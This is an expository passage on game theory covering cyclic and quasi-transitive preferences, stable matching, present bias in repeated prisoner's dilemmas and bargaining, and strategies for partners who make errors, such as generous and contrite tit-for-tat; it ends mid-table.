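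Quasi-transitive preferences are a milder departure from transitivity. Strict preference is transitive but indifference may not be, as with the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra grain of sugar. These preferences contain no cycles, but that doesn't guarantee an equilibrium when players move at the same time. Matching pennies, for example, has no equilibrium without randomising, even though both players have transitive preferences. Basu and Pattanaik (2018), in *Nash equilibria of games when players' preferences are quasi-transitive*, identify a set of axioms that guarantees an equilibrium.

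They also point out that intransitive indifference can lead people through a series of choices that they would regard as a mistake when taken together. Someone who wants to worsen an agreement's terms for the other party could exploit this by proposing only changes too small for that party to mind. The other party can defend against this by comparing each proposal with the original terms instead of the latest ones.

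Cycles do more damage when players move one after another. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, studied games in which players move down a tree until they reach an outcome, and each player can have any preference relation over the outcomes. He proved that the following statements are equivalent, and used the proof assistant Coq to check the proof:

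- Every player's preferences over the outcomes are acyclic.
- Every sequential game with these outcomes has a Nash equilibrium.
- Every sequential game with these outcomes has a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that is still a Nash equilibrium if play starts from any later point in the tree.

Subgame perfection matters for promises because it excludes plans that a player would abandon when the time came.

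If preferences are acyclic, each player can fill any gaps to make a complete ranking without reversing a preference. Backward induction then finds a subgame perfect equilibrium for these rankings. This is also an equilibrium for the original preferences, because removing the added ones can only remove reasons to change strategy. If a player's preferences contain a cycle, Le Roux constructs a game with no equilibrium by letting that player choose among the outcomes in the cycle. For Bo, this game is a single choice among A, B and C, and whichever he picks, he prefers one of the others.

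The player has to fill the gaps in their preferences before reasoning backwards. Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the bus but can't compare either with the ferry. The traveller can take a bus now, or go on to a terminal that has both trains and ferries. Reasoning backwards, the traveller might plan to take the ferry from the terminal, since they can't compare it with the train. They can't compare the ferry with the bus either, so they might take the bus now, even though they prefer the train and could have taken it. Any complete ranking with the train above the bus would have prevented this.

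Le Roux's theorem is about all the games that one can build from a set of outcomes, so some of Bo's games can still have a stable outcome despite his cycle. If a contract leaves him only A and B, he takes A. If C is also available, he prefers another option to whichever one he picks.

In Le Roux's game, Bo has to choose one of three outcomes, A, B or C. Fishburn and Rosenthal also let him choose any mixture of them. These mixtures form a triangle with A, B and C at the corners. Bo's preferences form a cycle around the edges of the triangle, but there is a point inside it, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), to which he prefers no other mixture. Le Roux's one-player game would also have an equilibrium if Bo could draw lots. But the draw would have to be the last move, because if he could exchange the result for the outcome he prefers to it, he would.

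### Dividing jobs

People also commonly use lotteries to allocate things they can't split. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) studies how to assign n objects to n agents, one each, when their preferences may be intransitive. It adapts a method from Hylland and Zeckhauser in which each agent gets the same budget of play money and buys chances of receiving the objects. Prices adjust until the chances bought for each object add up to one.

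Becker and colleagues prove that such prices exist whenever preferences are continuous and convex in much the same sense as in Shafer and Sonnenschein's theorem. No agent prefers another's lottery, because everyone could have afforded it. No other assignment can make every agent strictly better off, because each agent would then have to receive a lottery that costs more than their budget, while the prices of all the objects add up to no more than the total budget.

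There may still be an assignment that helps some agents and hurts none. In one of their examples, three agents divide a, b and c, which could be jobs. Two of the agents prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c. The third prefers b to a and a to c, but has no preference between b and c, so its preferences are intransitive but acyclic. The table shows each agent's chances of getting a, b and c in the market and in an alternative assignment.

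| | Market | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first two agents | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Third agent | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 |

The first two agents prefer the alternative and the third is indifferent, but the third would then envy the other two, because it prefers either of their lotteries to c. Becker and colleagues prove that every assignment in this example either causes envy or could be replaced by one that some agents prefer and no agent likes less. So one agent's intransitive preferences, even without a cycle, can force a group to accept either envy or a missed improvement. This problem can't arise among SSB agents if each has transitive preferences over the objects themselves, even if their preferences over lotteries are intransitive.

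### Choosing partners

When agents are matched with partners instead of jobs, both sides have preferences. A stable matching is a pairing in which no two agents would both rather leave their partners for each other. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that one always exists between two groups, traditionally men and women, if everyone ranks the members of the other group. In their method, each man proposes to the women in his order of preference, and each woman keeps the best proposal she has had so far.

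A single cycle in one person's preferences can make a stable matching impossible. Suppose Carl prefers Dora to Eva, Eva to Fay, and Fay to Dora. Each woman would accept only him, and all four would rather be paired than alone. Whichever woman Carl is with, he prefers another who is alone and would rather be with him. He would leave Dora for Fay, Fay for Eva, and Eva for Dora. If he is alone, he and any of the women would rather pair up. *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (Cseh and Juhos, 2018) gives the same example with the sexes reversed.

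If Carl has SSB preferences, he could choose a partner by maximal lottery, and before the draw he would prefer no other option. But the draw would produce one of the pairings above, and he would then leave his partner for a woman who was waiting for him.

Competition for one of the women can solve the problem. Suppose Hugo and Eva are each other's first choice. Carl can then stay with Fay. He would rather have Eva, but she won't leave Hugo, and he doesn't want to leave Fay for Dora. His preferences are still cyclic, but one of the options in the cycle is no longer available.

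People seem to have intransitive preferences about partners. *Stable marriage with general preferences* (Farczadi, Georgiou and Könemann) cites an experiment in which 62 college students compared three potential spouses, two at a time.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

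Seventeen students preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. Anyone who picks the candidate from each pair who is better on two of the three qualities will have this cycle. If all the students had chosen at random, about eight would have shown it, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Farczadi and colleagues study markets in which every man ranks all the women, but each woman can have any set of pairwise preferences over the men. They prove that deciding whether such a market has a stable matching is NP-complete. This means anyone can quickly check a proposed matching, but nobody knows a method that decides every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

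They do have a fast method for asymmetric preferences, where a woman never considers two men at least as good as each other. The men propose as in Gale and Shapley's method, but a woman accepts a man only if she prefers him to every other man who has proposed to her so far. With transitive preferences, she would only have to compare him with the man she is holding on to, who has already beaten the others. With a cycle, a man can beat the current one and still lose to someone she turned down earlier. If the method pairs everyone, the matching is stable, and if it doesn't, no stable matching exists. If the women propose to Carl in the example without Hugo, he turns all three down because each loses to another.

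Cseh and Juhos studied how ordered people's preferences must be for stability. They distinguish six degrees of order, starting with strict rankings and rankings with ties. The third is partial orders, which are transitive but can leave some pairs of options unranked. The fourth is acyclic preferences, which needn't be transitive. The fifth is asymmetric preferences, which can contain cycles of three or more options. The sixth is arbitrary preferences, which also let someone state that two options are equally good.

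The answer also depends on what people do when they have no preference between their current partner and someone else. Cseh and Juhos use three definitions of stability, which differ in when two people would leave their partners for each other. The table shows the limit they found for each definition. "At least" means that degree of order or higher.

| Stability | Two people leave if | A fast method exists if | Deciding is NP-complete if |
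|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Both strictly prefer each other | Both sides are at least acyclic | Either side can have cycles |
| Strong | One strictly prefers the other, who doesn't prefer their current partner | One side has rankings, with or without ties, and the other is at least asymmetric | Neither side has rankings, or either side is arbitrary |
| Super | Neither prefers their current partner | One side has at least partial orders and the other is at least asymmetric | Neither side has at least partial orders, or either side is arbitrary |

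Under weak stability, acyclic preferences also guarantee that a stable matching exists, even if they are intransitive. The proof uses the same idea as Le Roux's. It extends each agent's preferences to a full ranking, uses Gale and Shapley's method to find a stable matching, and then removes the added preferences, which gives nobody a new reason to leave. The guarantee doesn't extend to strong or super stability, where even ties can leave a market without a stable matching.

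If the men have strict rankings and the women have asymmetric preferences, the problem is NP-complete under weak stability, even if nobody has more than four acceptable partners. This doesn't contradict Farczadi and colleagues' fast method, which uses a stricter definition of stability. Under that definition, a woman leaves her partner for a man who wants her if she can't compare the two, whereas under weak stability she stays. If every woman has a strict preference between any two men, the definitions agree and the fast method works, however many cycles there are. The hard cases under weak stability must therefore include both cycles and pairs of men that a woman can't compare.

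Super stability is useful when participants have complete preferences but the organiser doesn't know all of them, because a super stable matching will be stable whatever the true preferences are. The NP-completeness results matter mainly to someone running a large market, since people choosing a partner for themselves can usually check directly whether that partner would prefer an available rival.

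### Cycles among consistent agents

A group can also cycle through agreements without settling on one when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Ivy, Jack and Kay are each looking for someone to share a two-person tent. Ivy prefers Jack to Kay, Jack prefers Kay to Ivy, and Kay prefers Ivy to Jack. None of them wants to be alone. If Ivy and Jack pair up, Jack and Kay would both rather be together. Once they are, Kay and Ivy would rather be together. Then Ivy and Jack would rather be together, which brings the group back to the first pairing.

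Bonifacio, Inarra and Neme (2021), in *Stable decompositions of coalition formation games*, call a series of coalitions like this a ring. Each coalition in a ring is better than the previous one for everyone who belongs to both. In their model, every agent has a strict and transitive ranking of the coalitions it could join, so rings arise from how different agents' rankings combine. The tent-sharers could avoid the problem if they formed two separate groups and only paired across them, because rings can't prevent a stable matching in a two-sided market with transitive preferences. If a two-sided market has no weakly stable matching, someone in it must have cyclic preferences, but the three campers can lack a stable pairing even if none of them does.

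Even without a stable arrangement, the group's behaviour is partly predictable. Bonifacio and colleagues use the idea of an absorbing set, a minimal collection of arrangements that a group never leaves once it enters. Every coalition game has at least one. A stable arrangement is an absorbing set by itself, and any other absorbing set contains at least three arrangements. The campers' absorbing set consists of the three possible pairs. Some games have both a stable arrangement and an absorbing set without one, so a group may keep changing partners forever even though a stable arrangement exists.

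This assumes that agents look only at the immediate result of a move. Jack gains by leaving Ivy for Kay, but he will stay with Ivy if he expects Kay to leave him for Ivy next and the changes to end there.

A prospective partner should treat the two kinds of cycle differently. Jack would never leave Kay, because she is his first choice, so he is a reliable partner for her even though she isn't one for him. When potential partners have consistent preferences, a person can look for one who ranks them first. This doesn't help with Carl, because whoever he is with, he would rather have someone else.

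## Partners whose preferences change with time

Carl is never content with his partner, because his preferences form a cycle at every moment. A present-biased agent, by contrast, can rank all its options on any day and can find an agreement that it prefers to the alternatives, but its ranking may have changed by the day it has to act.

### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

A consistent player with discount factor δ gives payoffs now, one round ahead and two rounds ahead the weights 1, δ and δ². Economists call this exponential discounting. Their usual model of present bias is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies every future payoff by a further factor β, between 0 and 1:

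1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

A lower β means a stronger bias, and β = 1 gives exponential discounting. The weight is multiplied by δ from one future round to the next, but by βδ from the current round to the next. A player's preference between two payoffs can therefore reverse when the earlier one becomes immediate.

Haan and Hauck (2023), in *Games with possibly naive present-biased players*, give the example of an unpleasant task that someone can do on 1 May or 15 May. Suppose it takes Lena four hours on 1 May or five hours on 15 May, her β is 1/3, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. On 1 April both dates are in the future, so she divides both costs by three and prefers the shorter job. If she promised a colleague then that she would do it on 1 May, the promise would be sincere. But on 1 May the four hours count in full, while the five hours still count as less than two, so she puts the job off.

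### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

To a present-biased player, one point in every round is worth 1 + βδ + βδ² + … = 1 + βδ/(1 − δ). Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, define the effective discount factor as the constant factor that gives this stream the same value. If we call it Δ, then

1/(1 − Δ) = 1 + βδ/(1 − δ), so Δ = βδ/(1 − δ + βδ).

In one of their examples, β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7. Then βδ = 2/7 and 1 − δ = 1/7, so Δ = (2/7)/(3/7) = 2/3.

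Suppose Lena plays the prisoner's dilemma from the first section with Omar, who uses grim trigger. Cooperating forever gives her 1 point a round, and defecting gives her 2 points now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good for her when

1 + βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + β).

The threshold is 1/2 for a consistent player, 2/3 for a player with β = 1/2, and 3/4 for a player with β = 1/3. In each case, meeting the threshold is equivalent to Δ ≥ 1/2.

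When β = 1/3 and Lena's δ is between 1/2 and 3/4, her unreliability is hard to detect. Suppose δ is 0.7 and the game starts next month. Today all the payoffs she compares are in the future, so β makes no difference. Measured in next month's points, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, and defecting is worth 2, so she intends to cooperate and will honestly tell Omar so. When the month comes, cooperating is worth only about 1.8 to her, less than the 2 she gets from defecting, so she defects. Omar would learn more by asking what she would do if the game started now.

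If δ is 0.9, Lena keeps the agreement, because cooperating is worth 4 points and defecting 2. But she is easier to persuade to defect than a consistent player with the same δ. An outsider would have to offer the consistent player more than 8 points, but Lena only a little more than 2. If the outsider asked her a round in advance, however, she would also demand more than 8. Omar is therefore safer if Lena's deals with outsiders take a round to come into force.

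### Forgiving partners

With these payoffs, a consistent player needs the same δ to sustain tit-for-tat as to sustain grim trigger, but a present-biased player does not. *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* (2025) finds, using theory and simulations, that present bias makes forgiving strategies such as tit-for-tat harder to sustain in a Nash equilibrium but has no significant effect on grim trigger.

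Forgiveness limits the punishment for defecting. If Omar plays tit-for-tat, Lena can defect once and then return to cooperating. She gets 2, −1, 1, 1, … instead of 1, 1, 1, 1, …, so she gains one point now and loses two in the next round. Cooperation therefore requires 2βδ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/(2β). However patient Lena is, her discounted loss stays below 2β, which isn't enough to deter her if β is 1/2 or less. Under grim trigger, she loses a point in every later round, and the discounted total grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Cooperation is then possible for any β above zero if she is patient enough.

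| β | Lowest δ for cooperation with grim trigger | Lowest δ for cooperation with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | None |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | None |

The table also shows that present bias does affect grim trigger when players are only moderately patient.

With β = 1/3 and δ = 0.9, Lena would cooperate with Omar indefinitely if he played grim trigger. If he plays tit-for-tat, she values cooperation at 4 points, but defecting now and cooperating from the next round on at 4.4, so she defects. In the next round Omar defects in return, and she would immediately lose a point by cooperating. She values cooperating at 2 points and putting it off for one more round at 2.4, so she defects again. She faces the same choice in every later round and never returns to cooperation, although she always plans to do so in the next round.

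The effective discount factor does not reflect this difference because it is based on a steady stream of payoffs. At β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7, Lena has the same effective factor as a consistent player with δ = 2/3. Both would cooperate with grim trigger, but only the consistent player would cooperate with tit-for-tat.

Omar doesn't have to punish forever. Suppose he responds to a defection by defecting for a fixed number of rounds, whatever Lena does, and then cooperates again. Lena loses a point in each of those rounds. At δ = 0.9, two rounds would deter a consistent player, but deterring Lena takes four. She gains one point by defecting, and the present value of her losses is only 0.8 points for three rounds but just over 1 for four. Longer punishments also hurt Omar, especially if partners sometimes defect by accident.

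### Which agreements can last

The usual test for an equilibrium in a repeated game is whether any player could gain by departing from it in a single round. For consistent players, passing this test also rules out gains from more complicated departures, but present-biased players can pass it and still want to depart later.

Chade and colleagues give an example with β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7. For the first two rounds, the first player is to cooperate while the second defects. They swap roles for one round, and then both cooperate forever. The second player's payoffs are 2, 2, −1, 1, 1, and so on. Most departures from this plan lead to permanent mutual defection, but if the second player cooperates in round two, both players cooperate from then on.

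In round one, the second player hopes to take this shortcut in round two because, viewed from round one and measured in round-two points, it is worth 7 and the agreed plan about 6.3. When round two comes, the plan is worth about 3.4 points and the shortcut only 3, so the player follows the plan. The agreement is an equilibrium in the sense that nobody wants to depart from it in the current round. But the second player's round-one and round-two selves disagree about what to do in round two. They would agree if the shortcut also led to mutual defection.

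Chade and colleagues prove that players can always remove the disagreement in this way. Any course of play that can result from an equilibrium can also result from one in which each player's present and future selves agree. The players only have to respond to every departure with the worst equilibrium for whoever departed. A departure then brings at most a gain now and a loss later. The self facing that choice is the most tempted, because it counts the gain in full and multiplies the loss by β. If that self can resist, so can the earlier ones, because both the gain and the loss are in their future. The method relies on other players to adjust the consequences of a departure, so a smoker trying to quit can't use it alone.

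This only works for agreements that the player will keep. At β = 1/3 and δ = 0.7, even Omar's harshest threat, permanent defection, would not make Lena cooperate permanently.

If players have consistent preferences and can base their choices on a shared random signal, raising the discount factor never removes an equilibrium payoff. Chade and colleagues show that this can fail under present bias. In one of their games, a player can lose 1 point now in return for better payoffs later, or refuse and get 0 now and 2/11 of a point in each later round. With a discount factor δ of 0.7 and a present-bias parameter β of 11/21, the worst equilibrium is worth 0.1 points a round to this player. If β rises to 12/21, the player gives more weight to the later payoffs from refusing, so the worst equilibrium rises to about 0.104, and the equilibrium worth 0.1 disappears. In another example, the payoffs that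 disappear are efficient, meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

This doesn't happen in the prisoner's dilemma. The harshest punishment there is worth 0 in every round, so its total value is 0 however a player weighs the rounds, and raising β or δ can add equilibrium payoffs but never remove them. Chade and colleagues prove the same for every game in which a player's minmax payoff (the lowest payoff the others can force on that player) is also a Nash equilibrium payoff of a single round.

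Very patient players can sustain a wide range of agreements even if they are present-biased. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient exponential discounters can, under certain conditions, achieve in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than their minmax payoff. *Self-control problems and the folk theorem* (Bernergård, 2019) extended this result to present-biased players, whether they stick to their initial preferences or always follow their current ones. The extended theorem covers many forms of present bias and treats players as patient if the sum of their discount factors is large. For Lena, the sum over future rounds is βδ/(1 − δ), and she cooperates with grim trigger when it is at least 1. Bernergård's *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players* (2011) also uses a stricter measure of patience, the discount factor between the current round and the next. Lena could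 never count as very patient on this measure, since her factor is βδ and can't exceed 1/3.

The folk theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. It also applies only to sufficiently patient players, and many present-biased players are not that patient.

Present bias can also weaken punishments. Firms that keep prices high by limiting production might punish a cheat by flooding the market for a while before returning to high prices. Every firm loses money during the punishment, so each must care enough about the recovery to take part. Obara and Park (2015), in *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, studied equilibria of such games in which all players choose the same action. They found that for some kinds of present bias, the harshest punishment leaves players with more than their minmax payoff, even if they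 are patient. That punishment may also have to alternate between better and worse rounds. The best equilibrium still uses the same actions in every round, as under exponential discounting.

### Experiments on delay and cooperation

Laboratory experiments on repeated games usually pay participants for all rounds at the end of the session, so their time preferences shouldn't matter. Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, had participants make all their decisions in one session but spread the payments over time. Participants paid weekly cooperated more than those paid monthly. Those paid monthly also cooperated more if the first payment was delayed, so that every payoff was in the future.

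Kim's thesis, *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics* (2017), gives details from an earlier version of the study. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, two players earned $4 each if both cooperated and $2 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $5 and the other got $1. After each round, the match had a 75% chance of continuing. Kim had 226 Brown University students play 20 matches each, changing partners after every match, and paid them for one match chosen at random. The weekly and monthly groups received their first-round payoff on the day of the session. The delayed group received it a month later, followed by monthly payments.

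| Cooperation rate | Weekly | Monthly | Monthly after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of first match | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| First round of last match | 84% | 68% | 90% |
| First round, all matches | 83% | 71% | 83% |
| All rounds, all matches | 72% | 63% | 77% |

The differences in the first match were not significant, but they grew with experience. Over all matches, both the weekly and the delayed groups cooperated significantly more in the first round than the monthly group, but only the delayed group did so when all rounds were counted.

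These results show fairly clearly that the timing of payments affects cooperation, though each group had only four sessions. They are weaker evidence that present bias caused the delay's effect. Before the game, Kim measured the participants' time preferences by asking them to choose between earlier and later payments. The average β was 0.98 over a week and 1.01 over a month, so the participants as a group had almost no present bias. About a third were present-biased over a week, but almost a quarter had the opposite bias, and some of this variation may have come from erratic choices.

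The theory also doesn't predict much difference between the groups. With Kim's payoffs, grim trigger requires βx/(1 − x) ≥ 1/2, where x is δ multiplied by the 75% chance of another round. The average monthly δ was 0.87, so a typical participant in the monthly group could sustain cooperation if their β was at least about 0.26. Cooperation and defection were both possible equilibria for most participants, and the delay may have affected which one they expected others to choose. In Kim's 2021 appendix to *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, individual β and δ did not significantly predict cooperation in the first round of the first match at the 5% level.

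Another experiment in Kim's thesis is closer to an ordinary partnership. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played one round a week for several weeks. More present-biased participants cooperated less, while δ had no relationship with cooperation. Participants with consistent time preferences were less likely to depart from their stated plan, and those whose preferences varied over time were more likely to break off cooperation. These are correlations, so other differences between the participants may explain them. But they are the more direct evidence about reliability, because the participants had time to change their minds between rounds.

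### Bargaining

In Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining, two people take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum. If the other person accepts, the bargaining ends. Otherwise a period passes, and the other person makes the next proposal. If both discount exponentially and care only about their discounted shares, there is one equilibrium, in which they agree immediately.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, found that the equilibrium is still unique, immediate and efficient with present-biased bargainers, under standard assumptions about how people value their shares, if both discount the first period of delay most heavily. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting meets this condition. Someone who rejects an offer always has to wait at least one period, so a present-biased bargainer already faces the delay they discount most heavily. The prospect of further delay adds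 no stronger threat that could support a different equilibrium.

The equilibrium may be a poor deal for the biased person. Suppose Lena and Omar divide $100, both have a δ of 0.9, and Lena's β is 1/3 while Omar has no bias. Lena therefore values a dollar in the next period at 30 cents now, and Omar values it at 90. If Omar proposes first, he offers Lena about $4 and she accepts. If she proposes first, she gets about $14. Without her bias, she would get about $47 and $53, respectively. They still reach an agreement, but Omar can use her bias to take most of the money.

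Bargainers can delay agreement if one of them discounts a later period of waiting more heavily than the first. Schweighofer-Kodritsch's 2017 version of *Time Preferences and Bargaining* gives an example in which two people, Od and Eve, divide a dollar. Both discount the first period by a factor of 0.9, but Od discounts the second by a factor of 0.45. In one equilibrium, Od opens with an offer so low that Eve rejects it, and in the next period they agree on 47 cents for him and 53 for her. They waste a period even though both know from the start how they will divide the dollar.

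Od can't avoid the delay by making a better offer. Eve will reject any offer between 47 cents and about 73 cents, because she expects to get 81 cents in the next period. Od would rather wait for 47 cents, which is worth 43 cents to him now, than give Eve 73 cents and keep 27 cents immediately.

Od's bias makes Eve's expectation credible. If he refused her offer of 19 cents in the next period, the bargaining would start again with another low offer from him, and they would agree only two periods after his refusal. With that wait, his 47 cents would be worth only 19 cents to him, so he would accept her offer. The delay they expect after a refusal therefore makes Eve's threat credible, and that threat causes the delay. If Od and Eve can make offers frequently enough, even a very small bias can cause delay.

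### Players who do not foresee their own reversals

Economists call present-biased people sophisticated if they know they will also be biased in the future, and naive if they expect their future selves to discount exponentially. Haan and Hauck point out that both Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Chade and colleagues assume sophisticated players. The bargaining results also require each person to know the other's preferences. Obara and Park's players likewise expect their future selves to follow the equilibrium.

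Foresight can be a disadvantage. If Omar plays grim trigger and Lena has β = 1/3 and δ = 0.9, a naive Lena expects to keep cooperating and does. A sophisticated Lena also cooperates if she expects to continue. But if she expects to defect in the next round, cooperating now is worth only 1 + 2βδ = 1.6 points, so she defects immediately for 2 and her pessimism is self-fulfilling. A consistent player with δ = 0.9 and the same expectation would still cooperate now, because this is worth 2.8 points. A sophisticated Lena therefore needs a reason to trust her future self, such as a personal rule she has kept so far.

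Haan and Hauck's example of saving shows a similar effect. A person with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 divides their wealth over three periods and values spending in each period at its square root. A naive person spends 67% of their wealth in the first period, expecting to divide the rest evenly. A sophisticated one spends 69%, because they expect to spend too much of the rest in the second period.

If Omar plays tit-for-tat, foresight keeps Lena from wrongly believing that she will make up for a defection in the next round, but it doesn't make her cooperate. She could choose a fixed rule for what to do when he is about to cooperate and when he is about to defect. Of the four possible rules, the only one she would actually follow is to defect in both cases.

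People seem to predict other people's delays better than their own. Haan and Hauck cite a classroom survey by Anastassia Fedyk in which students expected, on average, to finish their work 22 days before the deadline and expected their classmates to finish 9 days before it. They actually finished 7 days before it on average.

Haan and Hauck show that this combination can prevent bargainers from ever reaching an agreement. Suppose Lena and Omar are dividing $100 again, but now both have β = 1/3 and δ = 0.9. Each expects to be consistent from the next period on but expects the other to remain biased. Omar therefore thinks that Lena will accept about $4. But Lena expects to get about $96 when she proposes in the next period. This is worth $29 to her now, so she rejects his offer. In the next period she makes the same mistake about him, and they never agree. If both were sophisticated, the first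 offer would be about $23 and the other person would accept it.

The breakdown happens only if neither bargainer learns from the rejections. Real bargainers would probably learn something after a few rounds, and Haan and Hauck mention an earlier model by Akin that allows for this. But people who discount the next period so heavily would lose a lot from even a few rejections.

Sharing a resource is also harder when people foresee each other's present bias but not their own. If two such people fish in the same lake, each expects the other to take too much later and so has a reason to take more now. In Haan and Hauck's model, they exhaust the resource immediately. The effect is weaker when both also foresee their own bias.

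A partner's present bias can also help when the reward for cooperating comes soon. Haan and Hauck describe a 2021 model by Weinschenk in which several people work towards a shared prize, and more effort makes them more likely to win it. Present-biased people work harder to win the prize quickly, which partly offsets the temptation to leave the work to others. Naive people do better than sophisticated ones.

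## Partners who act erratically

Present bias gives a partner a motive to defect, but an erratic partner may defect without one. Such a partner means to cooperate and usually does, but occasionally defects by chance, perhaps after misreading a message or missing a train. The other player sees only the defection and can't tell whether it was deliberate. Punishing every defection would hurt partners who meant to cooperate, but a player who excuses them all encourages deliberate defection.

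### Tit-for-tat with slips

Suppose Nora and Paul, who both have consistent preferences, play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Both use tit-for-tat, but each makes the opposite of the intended move with a small probability ε. If Nora defects by mistake, Paul copies her defection in the next round, while she copies his earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start mutual defection.

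The table shows what they intend to do after each outcome, with Nora's move first.

| Last round | Intended next round |
|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| Cooperate, defect | Defect, cooperate |
| Defect, cooperate | Cooperate, defect |
| Defect, defect | Defect, defect |

Each outcome appears once in the second column, so if all four are equally frequent in one round, the intended outcomes are equally frequent in the next. Slips keep the frequencies equal because they change any outcome into another as often as the reverse. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) notes that once errors are possible, the long-run frequencies don't depend on how the game started. Nora and Paul therefore spend a quarter of their rounds in each outcome, and each earns (1 − 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.5 points a round instead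 of 1.

The error rate doesn't appear in this result. It only determines how long the decline takes. In round n, each player's expected payoff is

½[1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ].

With a 1% error rate, this is 0.91 in round 10, 0.68 in round 50 and 0.57 in round 100. With a 0.1% error rate, it is still 0.91 in round 100. Slips are therefore less serious in short relationships, or for people who care mostly about the near future. With δ = 0.9 and a 1% error rate, the whole game loses only about 8% of its value. If only Nora slips, both players still end up with 0.5, but it takes about twice as long.

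Grim trigger does worse, because the first mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat has a similar weakness when players move in turn, because each player answers a defection with another. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that in this version of the game, one mistake makes two tit-for-tat players defect until one of them makes another mistake.

### Forgiving at random

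Most of this loss comes from the retaliation. If both players ignored a slip, Nora would gain one point from it and Paul would lose two, and then they would go back to cooperating.

A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after its partner defects. With a 1% error rate, two such players average 0.92 points a round if g is 1/10, 0.96 if it is 1/4, and 0.98 if it is 1/2. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that, for a broad class of generous strategies, play always returns to mutual cooperation after an error.

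Paul can't be too generous, though, or Nora will defect on purpose. A deliberate defection gains her 1 point immediately. In the next round, he cooperates with probability g instead of 1. His cooperation is worth 2 points to her, so she loses 2(1 − g) on average. If she is very patient, defecting doesn't pay as long as

2(1 − g) ≥ 1, or g ≤ 1/2.

More generally, if cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, the limit on g is 1 − c/b. The limit is lower when the player is impatient. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, Nora's loss is 2δ(1 − g), and g can be at most 0.44.

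A generous player loses points to someone who always defects. With g = 1/2, Paul cooperates in half of all rounds and loses half a point a round on average, while the defector gains 1, as much as they would by cooperating. With g = 1/4, Paul loses a quarter of a point and the defector gains half a point.

Paul could instead forgive by a fixed rule such as tit-for-two-tats, defecting only after his partner defects twice in a row. But an exploiter who knows the rule can alternate between defecting and cooperating, and earn 1.5 points a round while Paul averages zero. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) points out that generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem by forgiving at random, but that random decisions are unpopular in public policy. For example, a regulator would have trouble defending a coin toss as the way to decide which violations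 to excuse.

### Apologising and starting again

The player who slipped can also repair the damage. Under contrite tit-for-tat, Nora responds to her own slip by cooperating while Paul punishes her with one defection. She doesn't retaliate, and both cooperate from then on. She gets 2 and then −1, and he gets −1 and then 2, so each ends up with one point less than they would have from two rounds of cooperation.

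Paul doesn't need to know whether Nora defected deliberately. She loses the same two points in the next round whether her apology is false or sincere, so a patient player can't profit from a false one. He won't cooperate again with a player who never apologises. But he and Nora must agree about who defected first. If he wrongly thinks she did, he will punish her, and she will see the punishment as an unprovoked defection.

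Yi and colleagues looked for a rule that repairs slips without this kind of judgement about fault. They checked all 65,536 deterministic rules that depend only on the last two rounds. To pass, a rule had to restore cooperation with a partner using the same rule and never let a partner exploit it repeatedly. It also had to exploit unconditional cooperators, because otherwise they could spread through a population using the rule and open the way for defectors. Only four rules passed, and none of them depends on the last round alone. Only one of the four also recovers when both players slip at once.

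A player following this rule plays tit-for-tat until they notice their own slip. They then do the opposite of their partner's last move until mutual cooperation returns, or until the partner defects twice in a row while the player cooperates. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes how cooperation returns. After Nora's slip, both defect, then only Paul defects, and then both cooperate. Each loses two points in total. A player who slips against a partner who always cooperates, however, goes on defecting.

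Win-stay, lose-shift needs less memory. The player cooperates if both made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After Nora's slip, both defect once and then both cooperate. Compared with two rounds of cooperation, Paul loses three points and Nora loses none, since she gets 2 and then 0 instead of 1 and 1. With these payoffs, she would therefore defect deliberately if she were even slightly impatient. You et al. find that the rule is evolutionarily stable only if c/b is below about 1/2 − ε, and here c/b is exactly 1/2.

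Win-stay, lose-shift also does badly against a constant defector, because it cooperates every other round. The table compares the rules by long-run average payoff per round. The first column of payoffs assumes a 1% error rate, and the others ignore errors.

| Rule | Both players use it | Player facing a constant defector | Constant defector |
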